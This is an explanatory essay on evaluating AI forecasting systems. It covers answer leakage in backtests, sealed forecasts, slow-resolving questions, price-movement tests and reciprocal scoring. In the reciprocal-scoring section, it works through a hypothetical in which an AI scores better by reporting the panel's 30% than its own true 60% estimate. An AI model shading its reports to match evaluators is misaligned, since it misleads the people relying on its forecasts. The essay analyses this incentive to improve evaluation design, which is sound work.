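When the gap is this small, the choice of questions can decide who wins. In spring 2026, the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric ones. If half the questions had been numeric and half yes-or-no, those averages would have put the bots ahead by about 0.5 points. The samples are too small to show that bots are better at numeric questions, but neither side should choose the mix of question types.

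Good Judgment would like public and private decision-makers to nominate the questions, over a range of time horizons, with both sides updating their forecasts on an open dashboard. It sells forecasts to such clients, so this format would favor its superforecasters. Good Judgment is still right that the spring 2026 results may not carry over to the questions its clients ask. Every question that season resolved between January and May, so the near-tie is evidence about forecasts a few months ahead at most.

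## How do answers leak into the test?

FutureEval takes months to produce a result, because every question has to resolve first. A developer who wants to compare two versions of an AI this week will usually run a backtest, asking questions that have already resolved while trying to limit the AI to what people knew beforehand. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by a company that builds AI forecasters, points out that nobody tests human traders this way, because they can't forget how the Brexit vote turned out. Language models can't forget either, but their training data stops at a certain date. A developer can ask about events after that date, as long as the answers don't leak in some other way.

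### Why backtested profits are fragile

Suppose an AI with no skill faces 100 questions. On 97 of them, the market price is 50 cents and the AI forecasts 50%, tossing a coin to choose a side if it has to bet. It has seen the answers to the other three and assigns 95% to the outcome that occurred. The table compares the case where contracts on those three outcomes also cost 50 cents with the case where they cost only 10 cents because the market was wrong.

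| | Leaked outcomes cost 50 cents | Leaked outcomes cost 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the market in average Brier score | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| Average profit from betting $1 on every question | $3 | $27 |
| $100 bet by the Kelly criterion becomes | $686 | about $85,700 |

A bigger test reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of leakage. A $3 profit on 100 even-odds bets could easily be luck, but if 300 answers leaked out of 10,000, the profit would be about $300, three standard errors above zero. Under the Kelly criterion, the AI bets only when it disagrees with the price, so all its bets are on leaked answers. Five leaks at even odds would multiply its money by 25, enough to pass the twentyfold test for ruling out luck.

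Leaks lower a forecast's error most on questions that surprised people. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that if a leak moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way toward the outcome, it removes *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error that the forecast would otherwise have had. Even a partial leak that moves the forecast only halfway removes 75% of that error.

Researchers tested the effect of leaked answers by training two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about resolved questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. With 64 documents per question, knowing the outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

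Profit can be even more sensitive to leaks than the Brier score. Suppose the market price is 10 cents and an honest forecast would also be 10%, but a faint hint of the answer raises the forecast to 19%. If the event happens, the hint has removed only 19% of the squared error, but a $1 bet on yes earns $9, the same as it would with the full answer.

### Answers hidden in the questions

Some answers can leak even when the AI can't use a search engine. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a developer running a backtest in 2025 could include the question with the answer "no". Nobody could have confirmed a "yes" until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so an AI that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule it out.

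Distant deadlines can give away a "yes" in the same way. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can appear in a 2024 dataset only if the war has already started. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early like this. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for an AI that knew they had resolved. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, but this removes many long-range questions.

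Questions written from later news leak answers in a different way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in the Daily Oracle benchmark was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that in advance, so the wording suggests the answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, without giving it any news, and it answered more than 80% correctly where guessing would get 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right.

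News-based questions also leave out things that stopped happening. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been unsure about a struggling company's revenue in late 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, few later articles will mention it, and a program that writes questions from those articles will probably never write one about its revenue.

### Search engines that return later news

Most AI forecasters search the web, and developers often rely on the search engine's date filter to keep out later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They searched for pages from before each question opened and used a language model to check roughly 100 pages per question. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

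| How later information got in | Example from a question that opened in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Someone updated the page | A missile tracker first published in 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023 |
| A sidebar showed newer stories | A 2016 article carried a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023 |
| The page had the wrong date | A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023 |
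| The page left something out | A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war |

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect of leaks on 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one Google result gave the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that stated the outcome or strongly hinted at it. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching therefore came from leaks. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because these 93 were chosen for having leaked answers.

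Even a correctly dated page can leak information through its position in the search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search for "Yamal" limited to early 2022 turned up a fan forum's discussion of a 14-year-old footballer who later became a star. Today's search engines rank old pages partly by what later turned out to matter, so an AI can infer later events from the ranking.

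*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three defences to a date filter: a language model that screens the search results, date limits on other tools, and a block on websites that settle the questions. But screening doesn't correct a biased ranking, and it can introduce another bias. If an article originally suggested the wrong answer and its publisher later corrected it, the screen removes a page that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

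### Measuring the leaks in one system

Alur and colleagues tried to measure how much later information leaked into the AIA Forecaster's searches. In one case, a search for information up to July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page.

They had a language model flag suspicious search results, then checked 502 results by hand. The model had flagged 16 of the 25 real leaks in this sample, along with 65 clean results. They applied these error rates to all 4,411 results to get the 1.65% estimate mentioned earlier.

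Next they tested whether the leaks mattered on ForecastBench. Removing every flagged response changed the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing its forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags raised the score to 0.1166. This is good evidence that obvious leaks didn't produce the system's result on that benchmark. The test is less informative about faint leaks, because the model was told to look for clear evidence that the forecaster knew the outcome.

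In their tests on active prediction markets, the same approach failed badly with another model. With gpt-oss-120b, the system scored 0.1076, apparently beating the market's 0.1106. But about 17% of its searches had leaked information, which affected 57% of the benchmark, and they dismissed the result as a "mirage". A low leak rate with one model therefore doesn't guarantee reliable results with another, which may search differently or make better use of what leaks.

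### Replaying the past from an archive

A safer approach is to store the web pages before anyone knows the outcome. FutureSearch sends out research agents while a question is still open and saves 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses for it, mostly news. The forecasting AI later searches only this collection. The first set had about 150 questions, and a second has 1,500, with roughly 15 million addresses.

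This prevents pages from changing, but the AI can find only what the research agents saved. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the system has also used live Google searches to rank the stored pages, so later events could still affect which ones come first. Someone also has to collect the pages in advance, so a developer who starts today can't build such a test for last spring.

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replayed Polymarket contracts against an existing archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each of 216 markets, they set the forecast date to the day before the market closed, or to the archive's last day if that came first. The AI could read only what people had posted before that date, and the market price on that date served as the human forecast.

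They tested nine fairly small open-weight models with and without the Reddit archive. Access to it improved the Brier score for eight of them, and the best, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179. Search can therefore help even when it can't reveal the outcome. The archive helped most with sports and awards. It hurt most in entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart and the models mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence. These results only compare each model with and without the archive, so they don't show that any model beat the market.

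The choice of markets also leaked outcomes into the test. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. They wanted to exclude events that Reddit users had ignored, but the rule also excluded those whose outcomes Reddit users had predicted wrongly, so the results probably exaggerate the value of reading Reddit. They then balanced the yes and no answers, although 83% of the resolved markets they started from had ended in no.

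Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, criticise that selection rule and try to avoid it. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026, mostly about events that were on calendars or in the news before that date. One search tool covers an archive of 20 million news pages and ranks results by keywords, using only documents from before that date. A second covers the live web, where a language model checks each page without seeing the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of about 302,600 pages.

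A screening model that sees the answer can withhold legitimate evidence. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that such a filter withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Hiding the best evidence available at the time can make an AI look worse than it is.

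On FABench, the archive alone gave the models about four-fifths of the improvement they got from using both search tools. The archive contains nothing from after the forecast date, so most of the benefit of searching wasn't leakage. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading models scored about as well as the market, and three scored slightly better.

That is weak evidence that they can match a good human forecast. There were only 54 questions, and half of the contracts taken directly from Polymarket had less than about $10,400 of trading in total. The price comes from less than a minute before the forecast, but in such a quiet market it may reflect a trade from days earlier. Some of the question-writing programs could also search the open web after the outcomes were known.

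### What the model already knows

An archive limits what an AI can look up, but not what it learned in training. Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally said it didn't know about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and city. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit, but the example shows why a model's denial is weak evidence that an event was missing from its training data.

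Asking the model to ignore later events doesn't work either. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after a given date.

To guard against leaks, testers usually leave a gap of a few months between a model's stated training cutoff and the first test question. Starting from the model's release date is safer, because a released model can't contain information about later events unless its developer updates its system prompt. But companies now release models soon after their cutoffs and replace them quickly, so a long gap leaves little time for questions to resolve, and most of the usable ones are short-range. If companies start updating models continuously, backtesting could become impossible.

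In FABench, Claude Opus 5.5 had a stated cutoff of June 2026, just before the forecast date of 1 July. Without search tools, it was the most accurate of the eight main models. Its lead was small and may have come from fresher knowledge of the situation, but some later information could also have reached its training data.

We can't tell from scores alone which explanation is right. A common check compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff, assuming that a leak would make it look more accurate on questions from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. None of the models could have memorised the answers, yet four did suspiciously better on the earlier questions, because models know more about the months close to their cutoff. They also proved that equal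 accuracy before and after the cutoff doesn't show that a backtest is free of leaks.

A sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak than a gradual decline. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5. Its average score worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), relative to forecasts that other OpenAI models had made live. But the estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and neither GPT-5.5 nor three other leading models showed a significant drop when compared with other companies' models, so the evidence that GPT-5.5 had memorised some answers is suggestive but not strong.

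Training a new model only on text from before a chosen date would solve this problem. FutureSearch mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train one on data up to 2019 and see whether it could anticipate Covid-19. Ye and colleagues cite two existing examples: DatedGPT, which is trained on text divided by year, and Talkie, a "vintage" model with a 1930 cutoff. Such models are useful for studying forecasting in general. But Zhang and Stadie point out that a model with a cutoff early enough to exclude the answers to every test question is too outdated to stand in for a current one.

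### What live forecasts fix

If an AI gives its forecast before the event happens, the outcome can't leak. Paleka and colleagues recommend trading live on prediction markets before making any final claim about a system. A cheaper alternative is a sealed forecast, which the developer records in advance and reveals later. Both methods leave three problems unsolved.

**Late entry.** An event can be settled in practice before its question resolves. An AI that bets on a month's rainfall on the last afternoon can mostly read the answer from a gauge. The tester should fix the forecast times in advance, counting from when each question opens. Counting back from when it resolves would make the forecast time depend on the outcome, because a question with a December deadline might resolve in March only if the event happens. A forecast taken one day before that early resolution would always fall on the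 day before the event.

A sealed forecast can beat a **stale price**, a recorded price at which nobody was still willing to trade. Live trading is better because every completed trade has a real buyer and seller. However, the seller may have forgotten to withdraw an old offer, and then the profit is real but is weak evidence of the AI's judgement.

**Selective reporting.** A developer can seal 20 sets of forecasts and reveal only the best, which is misleading. An AI can also skip questions, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol did with some political questions on FABench. Wang and colleagues scored them only on the questions they answered.

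On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch's AI forecast the revenue, margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500. A paper portfolio based on those forecasts returned 26.6% by May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the index. The forecasts were made before the results existed, so the results can't have leaked into them. But to rule out selective reporting, an outsider would need proof that FutureSearch fixed the portfolio's rules on the same day and didn't try several versions. Paper trades also don't test whether anyone would have sold at those prices.

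### How to seal and publish a forecast

Publishing every forecast immediately is the simplest method, but traders may copy it and move the price before the AI forecasts the same question again. A developer can avoid this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A sound procedure would be:

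1. Before the first forecast, publish the list of questions or the rule for choosing them, the forecast times, the version of the AI, the scoring method and the end date.
2. At each scheduled time, save all the forecasts in one file, with the exact wording of the questions, the time, the best offers to buy and sell, and the time of the last trade. Record any question the AI declined.
3. Add a long random string to the file and calculate the hash. Without the random string, a rival could try every probability from 0% to 100% until one gave the right code.
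4. Publish the hash at once through someone else, such as an independent time-stamping service or the organiser of a tournament, so that the developer can't backdate it.
5. After the questions resolve, release every file on the announced schedule, including the bad ones. Anyone can then recalculate the hashes and the scores.

A hash proves that a file existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only one. A developer could run several AIs through the procedure under different names. To prevent that, an outside organisation can register one entry per developer before the test starts, or run the AI itself at the scheduled times.

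## How can skill be judged before slow questions resolve?

Sealing a forecast keeps the answer from leaking, but nobody can score the forecast until the question resolves. FutureEval's spring 2026 season provided 99 questions that both the bots and the Pros answered, and Metaculus runs three seasons a year. At that rate, an ordinary paired test would take years:

| What the test has to detect | Questions needed | Time needed |
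|---|---|---|
| An AI that correctly says 60% when people say 50% | 590 | 2 years |
| A lead of 1.25 points, like the Pros' in spring 2026 | 1,300 | 4 years |
| An AI that correctly says 55% when people say 50% | 2,450 | 8 years |
| An AI that correctly says 52% when people say 50% | 15,400 | 52 years |

AI systems change much faster than this. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best language models' Brier score on ForecastBench improves by about 0.016 a year. In the two-year test, the AI leads by an average of 0.01, but the best available model would improve by about 0.03 over those two years. The result would describe a model that its developer had probably replaced. Updating the AI during the test avoids this, but the result is then an average over several systems and may not describe the latest one.

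### Faster schedules favour quick questions

Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week bot tournaments with about 60 questions each. Software writes and resolves the questions, so Metaculus expects the results to be slightly noisier. Ten rounds would provide about 600 questions in 20 weeks. However, comparing the bots with people would require a panel to answer about 60 new questions every two weeks. The short tournaments can also include only questions that resolve almost immediately.

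ForecastBench publishes an early ranking for an AI once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which usually takes about 10 days, and a full ranking after 50 days. A ForecastBench (2025) presentation lists eight horizons for these questions, from 7 to 3,650 days. Only the 7-day forecasts can have resolved after 10 days, and only the 7-day and 30-day ones after 50 days. Ten-year forecasts made today won't count until late 2036.

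The Forecasting Research Institute says its analysis suggests that the early rankings are robust, but three of the four models that led the superforecasters in March soon fell back. Even a stable early ranking would mostly measure skill at forecasting a week ahead. Good Judgment makes a similar complaint about the whole benchmark, because most of the questions resolved so far are those with the shortest horizons.

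Questions with deadlines add another bias. ForecastBench includes a market question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening within a year, and those that happen are spread evenly through the year. After three months, about five of the questions on these events will have resolved yes and none will have resolved no.

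| Average Brier score | After three months (5 yes, 0 no) | After the full year (20 yes, 80 no) |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Always says 60% | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The early scores make the worse forecaster look far better. Subtracting the market's score doesn't remove this bias, because an AI that overstates every probability would also beat an accurate market in the first three months. An evaluator can avoid the bias by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if it resolved earlier, but that means waiting the full year.

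### Does skill over weeks carry over to years?

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts of events up to 25 years ahead. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

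| | Nuclear powers | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than the others, and at 10 and 25 years they easily beat a rule that always predicted no change. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and errors on their subject grew 2.5 times as fast. Some of that growth came from the questions rather than from a loss of skill, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions less one-sided and raises the *p*(1 − *p*) term.

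The study shows that people can have useful knowledge about events decades away, but is weak evidence of how often they do. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage rests on very few events. The forecasters also had to round to the nearest 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and say the forecasters had little time to think.

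No AI has a comparable record. ForecastBench began in July 2024, so its first three-year forecasts will not resolve until July 2027. The evidence on shorter horizons is mixed:

- **Hours or days.** In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that some language models beat the market when the outcome was further away, but that the market was the most accurate shortly before resolution because it reacted faster to news.
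- **The day before.** *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared AI forecasts of economic statistics with the consensus that Bloomberg compiles. When the evaluators used each model's median forecast from the day before publication instead of its final one, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B swapped first and second place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.029 behind the consensus to 0.132 behind, which was worse than a simple statistical model.
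- **One or two years.** *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used language models to combine economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. The result was more accurate than a simple average one year ahead, especially for economic growth, but the advantage shrank at two years and was often no longer significant. The paper's explanation is that the economists' own two-year forecasts were too poor to improve much.

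The first two results show that the choice of horizon can change who wins, even over a few days. The third concerns AI working with human forecasts, so it doesn't show whether AI would beat people at a two-year horizon.

Simulated worlds avoid the wait, because a computer can run years of events in minutes. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), language models read reports about an invented world and answer questions about its future cities, technology and treasuries. They made almost no errors about the present, but their Brier scores on future events averaged between 0.220 and 0.313, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Their errors grew as they forecast further ahead. Among 30 models, the simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. Simulation therefore provides some evidence of real forecasting skill, but it is a poor substitute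 for real events, and an evaluator would still need human forecasts of the same worlds to trade against.

Some long-range forecasts can never be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that many old forecasts were too vague to check, and that a government agency may no longer reliably measure the forecast quantity by the date in question.

### Does the price move toward the AI's forecast?

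Backtests avoid the wait but risk leaking the answers to the AI, and checks for consistency between an AI's forecasts need no outcomes. Another early signal is whether the market price moves toward the AI's forecast. If an AI forecasts 70% when the price is 50 cents, and a week later the price is 58 cents, traders have moved toward the AI's view while the question is still open. Sports bettors similarly compare the price they got with the closing price, the last one before the game starts. A bettor who regularly pays 50 cents for bets that close at 55 has probably found real pricing mistakes, even after a run of losing bets.

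Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out the mathematics as part of their theory of proper betting. In what they call the momentum strategy, the AI holds 2(*p* − *q*) contracts and adjusts its position whenever its forecast or the price changes. If the next price is *q*′, its profit over that period is

2(*p* − *q*)(*q*′ − *q*).

This is the earlier profit formula with the next price in place of the outcome. In the example, the AI makes 2 × 0.2 × 0.08, or 3.2 cents. Gu and colleagues used this strategy in the live Kalshi trial described earlier, so Gemini's 80% return partly reflects how well it anticipated other traders.

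The later price can be a much less noisy measure than the outcome. Suppose the AI correctly forecasts 60% when the price is 50 cents. A month later, traders have learned the information behind the AI's forecast, and the price averages 60 cents with a standard deviation of 10 cents. If the evaluator scores the AI's forecast and the original price against that later price, the paired test needs about 25 questions instead of 590.

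But this works only if traders catch up before the question resolves. If the price had risen to an average of only 53 cents, it would still be closer to the old price than to the AI's forecast, and the AI would look less accurate than the market despite being exactly right. If traders never caught up, the AI would get no credit until the outcome was known. The test can also overrate an AI that predicts traders' overreactions to headlines but forecasts the events themselves poorly.

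The signal fails if the AI moves the price. Suppose an AI picks its forecasts at random, always 20 points above or below the price, and publishes them. Its followers trade on each forecast and move the price 2 points toward it. By the formula, the AI appears to make an average of 0.8 cents per question, although it knows nothing. If the price also varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 10 points, this average profit will typically be two standard errors above zero after 100 questions, and more questions will make the false result look more certain. The AI's own purchases have the same effect in a thinly traded market.

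Sealing the forecasts and not trading removes this influence. A developer who wants to publish some forecasts can publish a random half, seal the rest, and compare how the price moves in each group. But if traders start asking the same language model for advice, the price will drift toward that model's opinion even when the forecasts are sealed, whether or not the opinion is right.

### Can a panel stand in for the outcome?

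Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth can best predict its median by estimating the truth themselves.

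Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all give the 100 million that a quick search suggests, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the modelling, and that careful modelling leads to the same answer, the others can win only by doing it too.

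They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. All the questions resolved within a month, so the researchers could check the answers. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, a second that prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to a panel of superforecasters', and a third that prizes would be awarded at random.

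| Basis for the prizes | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random | −0.34 |

The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were better than the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, the reciprocal group was worse than the accuracy group by a small but statistically significant margin.

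This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes ordinary people try harder on short-term questions, but weaker evidence about skilled forecasters on long-term ones. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants were predicting a separate panel instead of each other, and that experts might be better at colluding.

Reciprocal scoring has a more basic problem when used to judge a superhuman AI, because it penalises the AI for being right when the panel is wrong. Suppose the AI knows that the real chance of an event is 60% and that the panel will say 30%. It would score worse by reporting 60% than by reporting 30%.

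| | AI says 60% | AI says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Squared distance from the panel | 0.09 | 0 |

Honesty improves the AI's Brier score by 0.09 and worsens its reciprocal score by the same amount. Karger and colleagues recognise this incentive against honesty for a forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article, and they propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help with facts people can find, but not with a conclusion that only the AI can reach.

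A high reciprocal score therefore shows that an AI can predict what experts will say, but it can't show that the AI forecasts better than they do. A language model trained on human writing might predict experts' answers very well.

### Short-term questions about long-term events

An evaluator can also ask questions that resolve soon and bear on a distant event. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a country will start enriching uranium next year. It thinks the country has a 50% chance of having a nuclear weapon by 2045 if enrichment starts next year, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Its overall forecast for 2045 is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%.

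The evaluator can score the 40% forecast for enrichment at the end of next year, but can't test the 50% and 20% chances of a weapon with and without enrichment until 2045. An AI could forecast enrichment very well and still be wrong about what it leads to. Even if the 50% and 20% are right, learning whether enrichment starts reduces the expected Brier score of the 2045 forecast by only about a tenth, from 0.218 to 0.196.

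The AI and the human panel also have to disagree on the short-term question, and a large disagreement about the distant future can mean only a tiny one about the near term. Suppose an AI puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and a panel puts it at 2%. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent, those figures compound to 22% and 40% over 25 years. But the AI gives a single year without nuclear war a 99% chance and the panel gives it 98%, so such a year hardly favours either forecast.

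In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest asking top forecasters to predict one another's judgements of how informative each short-term question would be. That could help an evaluator choose better questions, but it again makes human opinion the standard, so an AI that had found a more informative indicator than the forecasters had would get no credit for it.

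### Why long-dated prices are a weak reference

If a contract resolves in ten years, correcting its price means locking up money for ten years. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, but the contract costs 10 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 90 cents and receive 95 cents on average in ten years. In a savings account at 4% a year, the same 90 cents would grow to $1.33. The trader has no reason to correct the price, even though it is twice what it should be.

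The table shows how far the price of a 5% event can differ from 5% before a trader would earn more by holding the contract until it resolves than by keeping the money in the savings account. The figures exclude fees and any interest the exchange might pay.

| Time until resolution | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.0 cents | 5.3 cents |
| One year | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
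| Ten years | 3.4 cents | 35.8 cents |

A trader could profit before a question resolves if others corrected the price, but they would also have to tie up their money. Exchanges can reduce the resulting mispricing by paying interest on the money in open positions. Otherwise, the price of an unlikely, distant event can stay far too high, and an AI can beat the market just by giving all such events low probabilities.

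This distortion also undermines the price-movement test. Correcting the price becomes worthwhile as the deadline approaches, so an overpriced contract tends to fall even without news. An AI that had forecast 5% from the start would then seem to have predicted the drop. For distant events, a skilled panel's forecast is a better human reference than the price. Reciprocal scoring is more useful here, because it offers a way to pay the panel for careful work on questions that may not resolve for decades.

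## Can people verify an edge that exceeds their own?

Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can't tell whether a grandmaster's move was good, but can see who won the game. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes this point about chess programs, which have long been better than any human player. Similarly, nobody can tell just by looking whether an AI's forecast of 7% is better than a market's 20%. But with a few thousand sealed forecasts and their outcomes, someone who knows nothing about politics can calculate which side scored better.

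A larger edge is also easier to verify. If an AI correctly says 60% when people say 50%, an ordinary paired test needs about 590 questions to detect its edge. If it correctly says 70%, the test needs only about 130.

The accountant does need a complete, dated record. Bright Line Watch, a research group that monitors American democracy, published a good example, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It lists dated forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of Metaculus users, along with each system's written reasons. Questions stay on the list after they resolve, and even after Metaculus annuls them, so embarrassing forecasts remain visible.

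But a good record doesn't guarantee that any single forecast is sound. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than people. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. But in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then cut that chance to zero once Black had played it. A forecaster with an excellent average could make equally bad mistakes on a few questions that would hardly show in its score.

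### When the price already includes the AI's forecast

Trading against a market stops working as a test if AI systems come to set the price. In the earlier example, people give an event a 50% chance, AI traders correctly give it 70%, and the price is the average of the two, weighted by money. The table shows what happens to another AI that forecasts 70% and buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts at the market price.

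| AI systems' share of the money | Price | Expected profit per question | Expected score gap against the price | Expected score gap against people | Questions needed to detect a lead over the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 cents | 8 cents | 0.04 | 0.04 | 130 |
| 50% | 60 cents | 2 cents | 0.01 | 0.04 | 520 |
| 90% | 68 cents | 0.08 cents | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 13,000 |
| 100% | 70 cents | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | No number is enough |

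The AI is equally skilled in every row. In the last row, it earns the same profit as a program that copies the price, so an evaluator who looked only at profit couldn't tell them apart. Since nobody knows how much of today's trading is done by AI systems, a fall in an AI's profits could mean that it has got worse or that its rivals have caught up.

A panel of people working without AI would still reveal the full gap of 0.04, but keeping AI out is difficult. De Neufville writes that the best human forecasters now use AI for research and to supplement their own thinking. The panel would have to avoid chatbots, market prices and any news story that quotes either. If AI output moved its members only halfway toward the AI's forecast, from 50% to 60%, the measured gap would fall to 0.01.

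People working without AI may also be the wrong comparison for someone deciding whether to replace a team that already uses it. An evaluator could split a panel at random and let only half of it use AI. The AI's lead over the unaided half would show how far it exceeds human ability, and its lead over the aided half would show whether people still add anything to its forecasts.

Evaluators could also keep an old AI system whose lead over people they have already measured, and test new systems against it. If the old system beat a human panel by 0.01 and a new one beats the old one by 0.02, the new system's lead over people is probably about 0.03 on similar questions. This estimate gets less reliable each year, because the old system's training becomes outdated and it gets easier to beat.

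Agreement between AI systems is much weaker evidence. Astral Codex Ten compared two systems' forecasts of an event that nobody can check until 2040. FutureSearch's AI gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This offers some reassurance that the systems don't produce nonsense, but both may have made the same mistake after reading the same sources. Agreement also can't show that either AI is better than the superforecaster, because a better forecast would sometimes have to differ from hers.

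### Questions that never give a verdict

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, and nobody can score it unless the condition is met. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) surveyed 568 political scientists and compared some of their forecasts with those of AI systems and Metaculus users. Forecasts ranged from 4% to 11% on whether the US president would announce a suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) in 2027 or 2028. The political scientists also gave a 60% chance that such a suspension, once announced, would take effect for at least a day. If the chance of an announcement is 7%, there is a 93% chance that nobody will ever be able to score the 60% forecast.

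Using forecasts to make decisions creates the same problem. If an AI forecasts a 30% risk of recession under one policy and a 10% risk under another, a government will probably choose the second. The outcome is then evidence about only the 10% forecast.

In November 2026, Alexander drew on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute to describe a research agenda for finding out how well AI's success on ordinary questions carries over to harder ones. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because it didn't fully understand them. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at such questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than the average smart person, but hoped to have a better measurement within a few months.

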